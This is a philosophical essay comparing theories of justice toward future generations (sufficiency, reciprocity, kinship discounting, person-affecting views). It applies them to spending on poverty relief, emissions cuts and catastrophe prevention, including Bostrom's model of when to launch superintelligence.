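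Philosophers have proposed three rules for cases like this. Edward Page would maximise the number of people who have enough. Wolf would minimise the total amount of unmet need. Meyer would give more weight to benefits for people further below the threshold. One simple way to do that is to square each person's shortfall before adding up the results, so that a shortfall of 70 units counts 49 times as much as a shortfall of 10.

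| | Before spending | Help the future pair | Help the present person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have enough | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total shortfall | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Total of squared shortfalls | 5,100 | 4,900 | 2,700 |

Counting heads favours the future pair. Total shortfall is the same either way, and the squared rule clearly favours the present person.

Counting how many people reach the threshold makes sense if gains that leave someone below it do no good. If 100 is the dose of a medicine that people need to survive, then raising someone from 30 to 50 wastes the medicine, and the future pair should have it. Most deprivation is not like this, since a hungry person benefits from half a meal. Disturbingly, the rule would also approve of taking 20 units from the person at 30 and giving 10 to each of the two people at 90. Minimising total shortfall would treat that transfer as neither better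 nor worse than doing nothing.

Wolf accepts that his rule can require triage, which means helping the needy people who will benefit most rather than those who are worst off. Suppose that three quarters of the aid to the present person fails to reach her, so that 20 units raise her only from 30 to 35. Total shortfall then falls by 5 if the government helps her and by 20 if it helps the future pair. The squared rule still favours her, because helping her reduces the sum of squared shortfalls by 675, while helping the pair reduces it by 200.

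The number of people affected can reverse this result. With squared shortfalls, raising the present person from 30 to 50 is worth as much as raising 24 future people from 90 to 100, so a policy that did the latter for 25 or more people would come first. A climate policy might protect millions. Giving absolute priority to the worst off would avoid this reversal, but a government might then have to spend its whole budget on a tiny improvement for one person. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* argues that appeals to fundamental interests are hard to apply when those interests conflict, and defends weighing several principles together. Meyer's rule already requires some weighing of this kind, and it seems the best of the three for most kinds of deprivation.

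### Objections to a threshold

Richard Arneson objects that any threshold is arbitrary, because well-being comes in degrees and it is hard to see why a tiny improvement should matter so much more just below the threshold than just above it. Meyer and Roser reply that needs really do differ from wishes. If one person needs something and another merely wants it, the first has the stronger claim, because she will be badly off without it and the other will not. This supports giving priority to needs, but it does not show exactly where they end. Someone who cannot read is missing something important, but people could disagree about whether a secondary education is a need.

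The objection is much more serious for the strong version, in which a small error in placing the threshold can decide who has absolute priority. One response, in Timmer's *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, is to use more than one threshold. People below the lowest threshold have absolute priority over people above the highest one, but in closer cases, people below a threshold get only extra weight. A starving person then comes before any number of rich people, but a person just below a threshold does not automatically come before everyone just above it.

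A second objection is that a threshold permits large losses above it. If a careless policy leaves people in 2126 at 110 when they could have lived at 300, they still have enough. In Clark's "Horrible World", technology meets everyone's biological needs, institutions are otherwise just and people have an adequate choice of lives, but the lakes, rivers and species on which many human activities depend are gone. Most people would think whoever caused this had done something wrong.

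Rawls's requirement to pass on at least the equivalent of what one inherited would rule out some of these losses, though this depends on what counts as the equivalent of a river. Supporters of sufficiency can also accept that people have weaker claims above the threshold. Paula Casal uses the threshold to limit environmental damage, so that once everyone has enough, further human benefits no longer justify harming nature. These replies make the view more plausible but less simple, because governments must then weigh losses above the threshold against other claims.

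Extinction is the hardest case for a sufficiency view. If nobody lives after 2100, nobody after 2100 has less than enough, so the view may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one. Minimising total shortfall has the even stranger implication that, in the earlier example, it would be just as good if the two people at 90 were never born as if both were raised to 100.

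There are still reasons to prevent extinction, including the deaths it would cause. Samuel Scheffler argues that many present activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose much of their point if humanity were about to end. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a risk of extinction undermines people's security even if the disaster never happens. Both arguments rest on what is bad for people who exist, so neither depends on the absence of later generations being a loss in itself. Meijers notes that Rawls may have thought it good in itself for people to live together under just institutions. That would be a reason for a just society to continue, but it goes beyond the claim that everyone who lives should have enough.

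### Spending the $100 billion on those below the line

Rawls's savings principle gives little guidance on the $100 billion, because it concerns what a society owes its own successors, not poor people abroad. Needs-based views apply to everyone, wherever and whenever they live. By this standard, people in extreme poverty do not have enough, and many are in the position of the person at 30.

The case for emissions cuts is strong where they prevent future people from going hungry or dying, but weak where they make comfortable people slightly richer. The case for measures against catastrophe is also strong, because they protect people who will exist anyway from being killed, though it gains nothing from people who would otherwise never be born. Wolf's argument for protective saving adds a reason to preserve institutions that survivors would need. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 per death prevented,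 these measures also save far more lives per dollar than emissions cuts.

How poverty relief compares depends partly on whether people must have enough at every moment or over their whole lives. A year of cash transfers can lift someone above the line for that year, which meets the first standard, but it may do little to meet the second unless the money has lasting effects on health, schooling or income. Still, the recipients are clearly below the line now, whereas the $80,000 figure is far less certain. A government that wants everyone to have enough, and has little confidence in that figure, should put most of the money into poverty relief.

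## The case for stronger duties to nearer generations

A sufficiency threshold gives a child born in 2400 the same claim as a child born next year. Many people, however, believe they owe more to their own children and grandchildren than to strangers who will live centuries after them. Philosophers have tried to explain this belief through cooperation between generations or through family ties. On either explanation, duties should weaken as the cooperation or the family ties weaken.

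### Justice as mutual advantage

Some philosophers hold that moral rules are terms that self-interested people would accept because everyone does better under them. David Gauthier gave the best-known modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The theory offers sceptics a self-interested reason to be moral. But the agreement excludes anyone who can neither help nor threaten the others. That includes people in 2400, so the theory seems to leave the living free to use up whatever those people will need.

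David Heyd also doubts that justice can hold between people who cannot cooperate. But Meijers notes that philosophers who deny duties to future people can still appeal to impersonal obligations, which nobody in particular can claim.

Gauthier denied that his theory left future people out. In a passage quoted in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999), he pointed out that generations do not "march on and off the stage of life in a body". Everyone deals with people both older and younger than themselves, and this links people who never meet.

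### Why no cohort gains by breaking the chain

In *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), the philosopher Joseph Heath turned Gauthier's idea into a repeated game. A simple version needs only three equal-sized cohorts, A, B and C. Each works for one period and is retired for the next. A worker who supports a retired person loses 2 units of welfare, while the retired person gains 5, because people who cannot work need the goods more. Everyone's rule is to support the old unless an earlier cohort has refused to.

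When A is retired and B is working, B has two options:

| | Cost to B while working | Benefit to B when retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B supports A | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| B refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has nothing left to give B, but B still does better by supporting A, because C will support B only if B has supported A. C's threat to refuse is believable because, if B doesn't support A, the cohort after C will refuse to support C whatever C does, and C would give up 2 units for nothing by supporting B. If B does support A, C faces the same choice that A and B each faced when working, and gains 3 units by supporting B.

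Retirement works similarly. Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, observes that many workers in rich countries save about 20% of their earnings and expect to spend about 18 years in retirement. Even people with large private savings depend on the young to produce the food and care that the savings will buy. Younger people could break the arrangement by letting inflation wipe out the savings.

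Cooperation can also fail for demographic reasons. If C were only 40% as large as B and each worker gave the same amount, each member of B would get back 2 units instead of 5, no more than they gave. Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to study such breakdowns given actual population trends.

The chain must also have no known end. If C knew that no cohort would follow, it would gain nothing by supporting B. B would foresee this and refuse to support A. Heath argues that this gives later generations power over earlier ones, since a policy that will one day make cooperation worthless will cause it to unravel now. He saw signs of this in Canada in the 1990s, when some baby boomers wanted to leave the public pension plan. They had paid in too little and expected younger workers to refuse to make up the difference.

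If this is right, self-interest alone is reason enough not to use up the planet's resources. Nobody has to show that depletion would make any future person worse off, so the non-identity problem does not arise.

Arrhenius shows that the protection is much weaker than Heath thought. In his model, four cohorts are alive at a time and share a cornfield. A person who cooperates until the last period of life gets 27 units, while someone who stops cooperating at the start gets 16. The people alive today could use a fertiliser that improves their own harvest but ruins the soil for one twenty-year period eighty years later, when they will all be dead. The cohorts who live through the bad period would still do better by cooperating when they can, getting 22 units instead of at most 17, so cooperation would continue and the people who used the fertiliser would lose nothing.

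Earlier generations could even do permanent damage, as long as cooperating still left their successors slightly better off than not cooperating. Heath suggests adding a fair bargaining procedure to rule out such results. Arrhenius replies that the theory would then depend entirely on that procedure, and that self-interest would no longer explain why anyone should follow it.

### Passing on what one received

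People can also see indirect reciprocity as a matter of fairness. In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, Gosseries (2009) distinguishes "ascending" reciprocity, as in pensions, from "descending" reciprocity, in which each generation repays its predecessors by passing on at least the equivalent of what it inherited. Gosseries counts technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment as part of this inheritance.

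Brian Barry objected that a benefit nobody asked for creates no debt. Someone who gets a toffee apple from a stranger doesn't have to give toffee apples to other people. A defender could reply that inheriting a society is different, because people go on using what they inherited and would be free-riding if they let it decay. But earlier generations often built things for themselves. London built its main sewers because of the "Great Stink" of 1858, and it is hard to see how Londoners in 2026 could owe anyone anything in return.

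Another reply is that the living hold the earth in trust and were never entitled to use it up. This may be true, but the duty would then come from who owns the earth, and would exist even if earlier generations had done nothing to help. Barry's objection is weaker against pensions, because workers have a reason to pay whether or not they owe anyone a debt.

The amount a generation received is also a poor guide to new kinds of harm. No generation before the 1940s handed down nuclear weapons or nuclear waste. A generation could leave both, along with better medicine and more wealth, and argue that it had passed on at least as much as it received. Defenders of this standard can answer that a risk of disaster makes an inheritance worth less. But they then need to say how much less, and they can't work that out from what earlier generations left.

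The standard can also fall over time, since a generation that inherits a ruined climate seems to owe the next no better. Defenders can say that each generation owes what it should have received, but they need another principle, such as a sufficiency threshold, to determine what that was. A duty not to cause serious harm deals with these cases more directly because it does not depend on what anyone inherited, and there is no obvious reason for it to be weaker when the victims live later.

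### Favouring one's own descendants

Most people think parents may favour their children over strangers, and may favour their grandchildren too, though less strongly. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, asks whether a whole society may do the same and give each generation less weight than the one before. He calls this "discounting for kinship". His title comes from Nicholas Stern, who rejected pure time preference but thought this argument for it had "some traction".

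The argument is consistent with the claim that a headache in 2126 is just as bad as one today. A man can care most about his wife without believing she has higher moral status than other women. Similarly, the living can care more about their children's generation without thinking that later people matter less in themselves. When people live matters only because later descendants are usually more distant relatives.

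Parfit thought that special relationships make no difference when people inflict grave harms, but Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Most people would think it much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger, even to save five others. However, this example shows only that kinship adds a reason against harming someone, not that people may be careless with strangers. Partiality therefore seems a better excuse for failing to help distant generations than for polluting their air.

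Partiality also justifies only limited discounting, because it gives relatives extra weight on top of what everyone is due. A distant descendant should therefore never count for less than a living stranger. With a constant δ of 1.5%, people in 500 years would have 1/1,710 of the weight of people today. A society could justify that only if it would also put one of its own members ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He suggests that future people should never have less than 1/500 of the weight of people today.

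The size of δ therefore depends on how far a society may favour its own members over living strangers. If it may give them k times as much weight, its average δ over T years can be at most k^(1/T) − 1:

| Weight of a member relative to a living stranger (k) | Highest average δ over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.46% | 0.23% |
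| 500 | 6.4% | 1.25% | 0.62% |

Partiality can thus support a substantial δ over a century but not over a millennium. The rate has to fall with time, so later governments may reverse earlier plans. Mogensen does not think this is irrational, since the later government would act for different people with different relatives.

Even a δ of this kind may not protect the present from large sacrifices. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for every person alive today. If each future person had 1/500 of the weight of a present person, future people together would still count for 20 times as much as everyone now living. Schmidt and Barrett consider discount rates based on partiality too low to challenge longtermism.

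It also matters whether partiality is required or merely allowed. A parent may buy her child an expensive present, but she may also buy a cheap one and give the difference to children in extreme poverty. Mogensen thinks people are required to favour closer relatives to some extent, but are allowed to favour them far more than that. A society may therefore be permitted to use a high δ, but it cannot use that δ to show that doing more for the future would be a mistake.

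### Whether a government may be partial

Officials have to be impartial among the people they serve, but few people expect them to be equally generous to everyone else. The French government, for example, runs schools for children in France. If citizens may favour their near descendants, officials can act on that preference without favouring their own families. A government that favours near generations therefore need not be corrupt in the way that a judge who favoured her own children in court would be.

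A better objection is that future citizens will be citizens too. In 2017 Austria sold bonds that it will repay in 2117, when almost nobody who voted for the 2017 government will be alive. If a government's special duties come from citizenship, an Austrian in 2117 will have the same tie to the state as one living now. Only kinship weakens over generations, and it is not obvious that a state should base its policies on it.

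Kinship also gives a country no reason to discount the welfare of future foreigners relative to that of foreigners alive today. For most Danes, people in Bangladesh today and people in Bangladesh in 2126 are equally strangers. When Denmark chooses between foreign aid and emissions cuts that will mostly protect foreigners, the kinship argument doesn't justify a δ above zero.

Mogensen tries to avoid this result by treating everyone now alive as a group. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people only by working together. One of the three is the first mother's son, another is the second mother's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Mogensen argues that the world community similarly has special reason to care about the next generation, because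 it consists of the community's children. Everyone born later will also be a descendant of the group, so a single δ can apply to them all.

Mogensen leaves open how individual ties combine into reasons for the group, and adding them up could undermine his argument. If a person's partiality halves with each generation, a child's two parents each count for a half, its four grandparents for a quarter and its eight great-grandparents for an eighth, so each generation's total is one. If the group's partiality is this sum, the world community would have a reason to discount only if each person's partiality fell by more than half with each generation.

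### Why the living need successors

Scheffler claims that many present activities depend on humanity's survival. If so, people have a reason to care about later generations that is not a duty to strangers. To support the claim, he imagines that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that scientists would abandon work that takes fifty years, novelists would lose the readers they had imagined, and people who keep a tradition alive would have nobody to pass it on to. He thinks even games and music might give less pleasure.

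If so, the living depend on people they will never meet, and their power over the future is less one-sided than it looks. Harry Frankfurt replied that many activities are worth doing for their own sake. A mathematician, for example, might enjoy a hard problem even if nobody would ever build on the solution. Scheffler's claim is a conjecture about how people would react, but it requires only that many activities would lose their value, not all of them.

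This reason does not apply equally to all future generations. Scheffler discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Audiences find his worry funny, and few people worry about the death of the Sun. People seem to need humanity to continue for a long time, but not forever. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people today a strong reason to prevent extinction this century, but little reason to make people in 2400 richer.

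### Spending the $100 billion on one's own

These views favor measures against catastrophe most strongly. Most of the American life-years these measures would save belong to people who are already alive, so discounting for kinship makes little difference. A catastrophe would also kill the workers who will support today's middle-aged. Even if the United States counted only American lives, and Americans' share of the deaths matched their share of the world's population, the earlier estimate of $80,000 per life would rise to only about $2 million.

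The choice between poverty relief and emissions cuts depends on who is deciding. For a rich country, both mostly help foreigners, so kinship gives no reason to prefer those alive now. If the world community is deciding and accepts Mogensen's argument, today's poor are among its members, while later people are more distant relatives. If k is 10 and δ is constant over the century, preventing a death in fifty years counts for about a third as much as preventing one now. If all the deaths that emissions cuts prevent would have come in fifty years, the cost of preventing one would rise from $442,000 to the equivalent of about $1.4 million, and poverty relief would look better.

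On a strict mutual-advantage view, justice covers only people who can benefit one another. This would exclude people in extreme poverty, who can offer rich countries little, along with people in 2400. Few would accept that, which is a good reason to doubt that mutual advantage is the whole of justice.

A rich country that believes in stronger duties to nearer generations should therefore put most of the money into preventing catastrophe. If it doubts that the money would cut the risk by one chance in 4,000, the same partiality would probably lead it to spend the money at home.

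## The case for putting existing people first

Someone who discounts for kinship still gives a little weight to everyone who will ever live. Defenders of a person-affecting view doubt that people who may never live have any claim. They think morality is about making people's lives go well, and someone who never exists has no life that could have gone better.

### Why creating a happy person benefits nobody

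Curing a child of malaria makes that child better off, but if a child who would have had a good life is never conceived, nobody misses out. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this idea by favouring "making people happy" while staying "neutral about making happy people". *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* expresses it as the principle that, if all else is equal, people are permitted but not required to create someone who would enjoy a good life.

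This view fits what most people believe about having children. A couple who could raise a happy child and decide not to may disappoint their own parents, but they have not mistreated the child they never had. Yet future lives could contain love, knowledge and everything else that makes present lives worth living, so it can seem strange not to care whether anyone lives them. Defenders of the view can agree that such lives would be good for the people living them, while denying that this gives anyone a reason to create those people.

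Most people who favour putting existing people first still see a reason not to create a miserable life. John Stuart Mill thought parents should not have a child who would lack "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It is hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour. The usual answer is that a miserable person exists and can complain, while someone who never lives cannot.

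Neutrality about creating people is not enough to justify putting existing people first. People will almost certainly be living in 2200, and leaking nuclear waste would be bad for them, whoever they turn out to be. To justify giving priority to the living, one must also claim that present choices rarely make any particular person in 2200 worse off. Parfit gave an argument for this claim, although he saw it as a problem to solve.

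### Parfit's depletion case

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a society that can either conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that any life above zero is worth living:

| Policy | Welfare over the next two centuries | Welfare in later centuries |
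|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 80 | 80 |
| Deplete | 85 | 30 |

Depletion looks plainly wrong, but a resource policy, like the climate policy described earlier, would change which children are conceived. A person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The differences in who is born would spread with each generation. Parfit pointed out that few people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. After two centuries, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

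The people living at 30 therefore can't say that depletion made them worse off. Under conservation they would never have lived, and their lives are worth living. The non-identity problem leaves three claims that all seem true but cannot all be true together:

- An act is wrong only if it makes some person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- Depletion makes nobody worse off than she would otherwise have been.
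- Depletion is wrong.

Parfit rejected the first claim. He compared two medical programmes. Under either one, a thousand healthy children would be born each year instead of a thousand disabled children. One programme would treat women who are already pregnant, helping the children they are carrying. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so different children would be born. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

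David Boonin keeps the first claim and accepts that depletion is not wrong. His position is consistent, but hard to believe in other cases. It would also excuse a government whose buried waste killed thousands of people in 2300, as long as their lives had been worth living and they would never have existed under a safer energy policy.

### Harm as falling below a threshold

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong and weak person-affecting views. On the strong view, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the weak view, there must still be a victim who exists at some time, but what matters is how the act treats her, and she need not have been better off without it.

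The weak view needs another test of harm. The usual test is a threshold, on which an act harms a person if it causes her to live below a certain standard. If the threshold is 40, depletion harms everyone who lives at 30. They can complain that earlier people left them without something everyone is entitled to, such as clean water. According to Schmidt and Barrett, many political philosophers accept at least that people owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below a sufficient standard, or in conditions where others will violate their rights.

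Like sufficiency theories of justice, this test ignores losses above the threshold. The threshold is also hard to set. If it is zero, where life stops being worth living, depletion harms nobody and the non-identity problem returns. If it is 40, a woman in extreme poverty who has a child with a welfare level of 30 counts as harming the child, even if both are glad the child was born. A defender could say that the woman's act is justified, or that the blame lies with whoever keeps her poor. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that causing someone to live below the threshold is not always wrong.

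Threshold harm also fits badly with neutrality about good lives. Together they imply that a future with 999 million people at a welfare level of 80 and one million at 30 would be worse than one in which nobody lived at all, because the million count against creating it and the 999 million count for nothing. To avoid this, defenders must let good lives count for something, at least when they come with bad ones.

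Other philosophers ask whether the living gave proper weight to future people's claims, rather than how well off those people end up. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, uses this approach to argue that a policy can wrong future people by putting their interests at risk. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, describes a generation that chooses trivial benefits for itself over protecting the climate for people in two thousand years. Even if a later generation repairs the damage and nobody in the distant future suffers, Floris thinks the first generation wronged those distant people when it made that choice.

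Floris explains how people who don't exist yet can have rights now by calling them "expected persons", meaning people sufficiently likely to exist. Floris compares them to the dead, who no longer exist but whose wishes the living can still respect. But expected persons have a lower moral status than actual ones, so their rights are weaker, other things being equal. A vital right of a future person can still override a less important right of someone alive today.

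This is an attractive way to put existing people first without ignoring everyone else. But a dead person was a particular individual, whereas who is alive in two thousand years will depend on climate policy. The rights must therefore belong to whoever lives then.

### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

A duty to whoever lives in 2200 does not require us to ensure that anyone is alive then. Schmidt and Barrett ask who would have been treated unjustly if nobody came to exist, and find it hard to name a victim. Nobody has a right to be created, and preventing someone's existence does not set back any interests she has.

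In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction can wrong existing people by causing them pain, early death or distress, but that it wrongs nobody by preventing future people from existing. On this view, human extinction would not be wrong if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

Most actual causes of extinction would kill people, so preventing them can still be a matter of justice. But Schmidt and Barrett doubt that this supports the special importance longtermists give to extinction. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a disaster that kills everyone causes 82 million more deaths than one that kills 99%, which makes it about 1% worse if we count only existing people. Longtermists think it is far worse than that, because the survivors of the smaller disaster might rebuild.

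Threshold harm can even reverse the ranking. If the survivors' descendants live in misery for centuries, they all have complaints, while extinction leaves nobody to complain. The view therefore implies that it could be better for the last 82 million people to die childless than to have struggling descendants, so it is clearly incomplete.

A general duty to promote justice does not easily fill this gap. If justice is only the absence of injustice, extinction would achieve it perfectly, which Schmidt and Barrett expect many people to find absurd. If the duty is to increase total justice, it seems to require creating more people, but nobody thinks a larger population makes a country more just.

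### Tiny risks to many people against a grave harm to one

Even if the non-identity problem has a solution, future people's claims may be weak because present people can do little for each of them. Curran makes this argument in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, assuming that future people have the same kinds of claim as anyone else and that present choices do not change how many of them there will be.

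She uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, people may object to a principle only for its effects on individuals. These objections must be compared one at a time, so a hundred headaches cannot together outweigh one death.

In one of Curran's examples, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease. A government can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or pay for an expensive treatment for Arthur, who already has the disease and will almost certainly die without it. The pill would save 5,000 lives on average, but it reduces each person's risk of dying by only 1 in 20,000, while the treatment saves Arthur from near-certain death. If the government compares complaints one at a time, it must save Arthur.

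Some contractualists judge a policy by what will happen to people rather than by each person's chances beforehand. Curran illustrates the difference with a case in which exactly one of a million people will die unless all of them take a pill that causes nausea. Each person would do better to refuse the pill, because her own risk is so small. But if they all refuse, somebody will die, and that person's complaint is far stronger than a complaint about nausea. By this reasoning the government could choose the pill over Arthur, since about 5,000 people will die without it and contractualists can accept saving the greater number.

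However, this works only if the risks are independent. An asteroid that could end humanity would kill everyone or no one. If the disease also killed everyone or no one, there would be a 99.995% chance that nobody died, and 5,000 deaths would not be a possible outcome. Each of the 100 million people would then have a complaint about death, discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint would again be the strongest.

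*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) extends the argument to theories that allow some adding up of harms across people. On these theories, preventing ten cases of quadriplegia can outweigh preventing one death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to compare with dying. Tiny chances of death can't be added up in this way, because each is too minor to compare with dying. Suppose a donor can save ten patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill 100 million people. Reducing the risk saves 50 lives on average, but it raises each person's chance of survival by only one in two million.

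The obvious objection is that governments routinely protect people from unlikely disasters, and should. Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but contractualism seems to require the government to treat one dying patient instead. She admits this is hard to accept.

Curran replies that governments can justify disaster prevention as a programme. Volcanoes, floods and earthquakes are common enough that a programme against them will probably save someone, even if any one project probably won't. With 2,000 such cities facing independent risks, for example, there would be a 63% chance of at least one volcano erupting. She thinks measures against catastrophes such as extinction are different, because nobody can reasonably expect them to save a life.

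This makes too much depend on how officials group their decisions. A small country with a single volcano has no large programme, but it should still protect its city. Officials could also put asteroid defence in the same programme as flood defence, and the combined programme would almost certainly save lives. Curran's argument works best against imposing a grave harm on one person to give many others a tiny benefit. It is weaker against taxes that cost each person little, although the money could still have gone to someone like Arthur.

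### How long existing people should wait for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies a person-affecting view to AI that could transform medicine but might also kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

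Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. An immediate launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success only raised life expectancy to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die eventually without new medicine.

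But people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of the people still alive die during each year of delay, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at a 3% discount rate |
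|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it reaches 19% after 9.4 years. Waiting another year would then raise the chance of success from 81% to about 83%, which, without discounting, is no longer enough to make up for the people who would die in the meantime. If progress is very slow, it is better to launch at once because waiting barely reduces the risk. A short delay is better when progress is very fast, since the work is soon done.

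The 3% rate is a pure time preference, δ, applied to people's own later years. It matters most when safety progress is slow. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years and one of 40 years counts for about 18, so the break-even risk for an immediate launch falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who cares less about the distant future should therefore accept much less risk. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would be far better, because impatient people would want that improvement sooner.

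In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy. Many of its results favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life but makes too many of the deaths happen early. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the rate while waiting were 1%, to allow for the ageing of people now alive, the same formula would give a best delay of about 17 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 8%.

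Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In reply to a critic, Bostrom also said that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise even at a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable.

Even for existing people, average life expectancy doesn't show who benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people received the new treatments. The average would still be 176 years, so the formula would allow a risk of up to 77%, although nine in ten people would face that risk without receiving the treatments. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, but this is true only if they would share in the benefits.

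The formula also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. It would therefore justify killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good replies, but they rely on moral reasons that the formula leaves out.

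The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should take the risk of launching superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that the analysis can inform whoever ought to make the decision, just as a patient can hear the odds and then decide for herself. But a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while people who launch superintelligence would also risk the lives of everyone who refused.

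People also care about their children. Bostrom expects this to make little difference overall, since older people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an early launch for their parents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who already exist. Haggstrom also cares about later generations, and suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a thousand years of life. He cites no survey, but even a moderate concern for posterity would matter. In the example with a 9.4-year delay, if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

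### Spending the $100 billion on people alive now

Measures against catastrophe lose little of their value on a person-affecting view. The earlier estimate of $80,000 per life counts only people whom a catastrophe would kill, and most of them are already alive. If a fifth of the benefit went to people not yet born, excluding them would raise the cost to $100,000 per life.

Counting only existing people weakens the case for emissions cuts more, because many of the deaths the cuts prevent would come late in the century. If half of all the prevented deaths would be among people not yet born, excluding them doubles the cost per life saved from $442,000 to about $880,000. A weak person-affecting view counts later victims as well, so the cost stays at $442,000.

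The choice between preventing catastrophe and relieving poverty depends on whether small benefits to many people can add up. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by one in 4,000 reduces the average person's risk of death by about one in 6,600. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about two days of life. A cash transfer of $1,000 could double a very poor person's consumption for a year, so if governments compare claims one at a time, the poor person's claim is much stronger. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) similarly argues that contractualists should help the world's poorest people before trying to reduce existential risk.

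But refusing to add up small benefits also makes it hard to justify protecting a city from a volcano. Someone who puts existing people first should therefore add up small benefits to some extent. They should spend most of the money on preventing catastrophe if the estimate of one in 4,000 is roughly right, but if the true effect is much smaller, poverty relief would do more for the living.

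## The case for putting today's poor first

The people alive today include billionaires as well as the 824 million who live in extreme poverty. Some philosophers and economists think governments should relieve severe deprivation now before spending much on the future. They can still accept that future people matter as much as present ones.

Those who would put today's poor first argue, in part, that today's deprivation is certain. We know that people are hungry in 2026, but the value of trying to prevent a catastrophe depends on a guess about how much the risk would fall.

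Deprivation is also urgent, because a child who is malnourished in her first years may never make up the lost growth. Hunger in 2126 will be just as urgent, but the people who suffer it will have contemporaries who can help them and who will probably be richer than people are today. Only people alive now can help today's poor. This is a good reason to leave some future problems to future people, but it does not apply to carbon dioxide emissions or human extinction, because only earlier generations can prevent those harms.

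Today's poor also have a claim based on injustice. Schmidt and Barrett observe that many former colonies still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that their colonisers set up. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counts the neglect of tropical diseases among the continuing effects of European colonisation. Where rich countries helped to cause poverty, relieving it is a matter of justice as well as beneficence. People disagree about how much of today's poverty has such causes. Rich countries' emissions also harm poor people who are not yet born, so the same argument supports cutting emissions.

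### Subsistence and luxury emissions

Climate policy can make poor people poorer, for example by raising the price of cooking fuel. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that a fair policy must consider what people's emissions are for. Methane from the rice a farmer grows to feed her family is a subsistence emission, while the emissions from a weekend flight abroad are luxury emissions. Shue thought it unfair to make poor people give up necessities so that rich people could keep luxuries, even if cutting emissions that way would cost less. If countries set up a market in emission permits, he wanted poor people to have some permits that nobody could buy from them.

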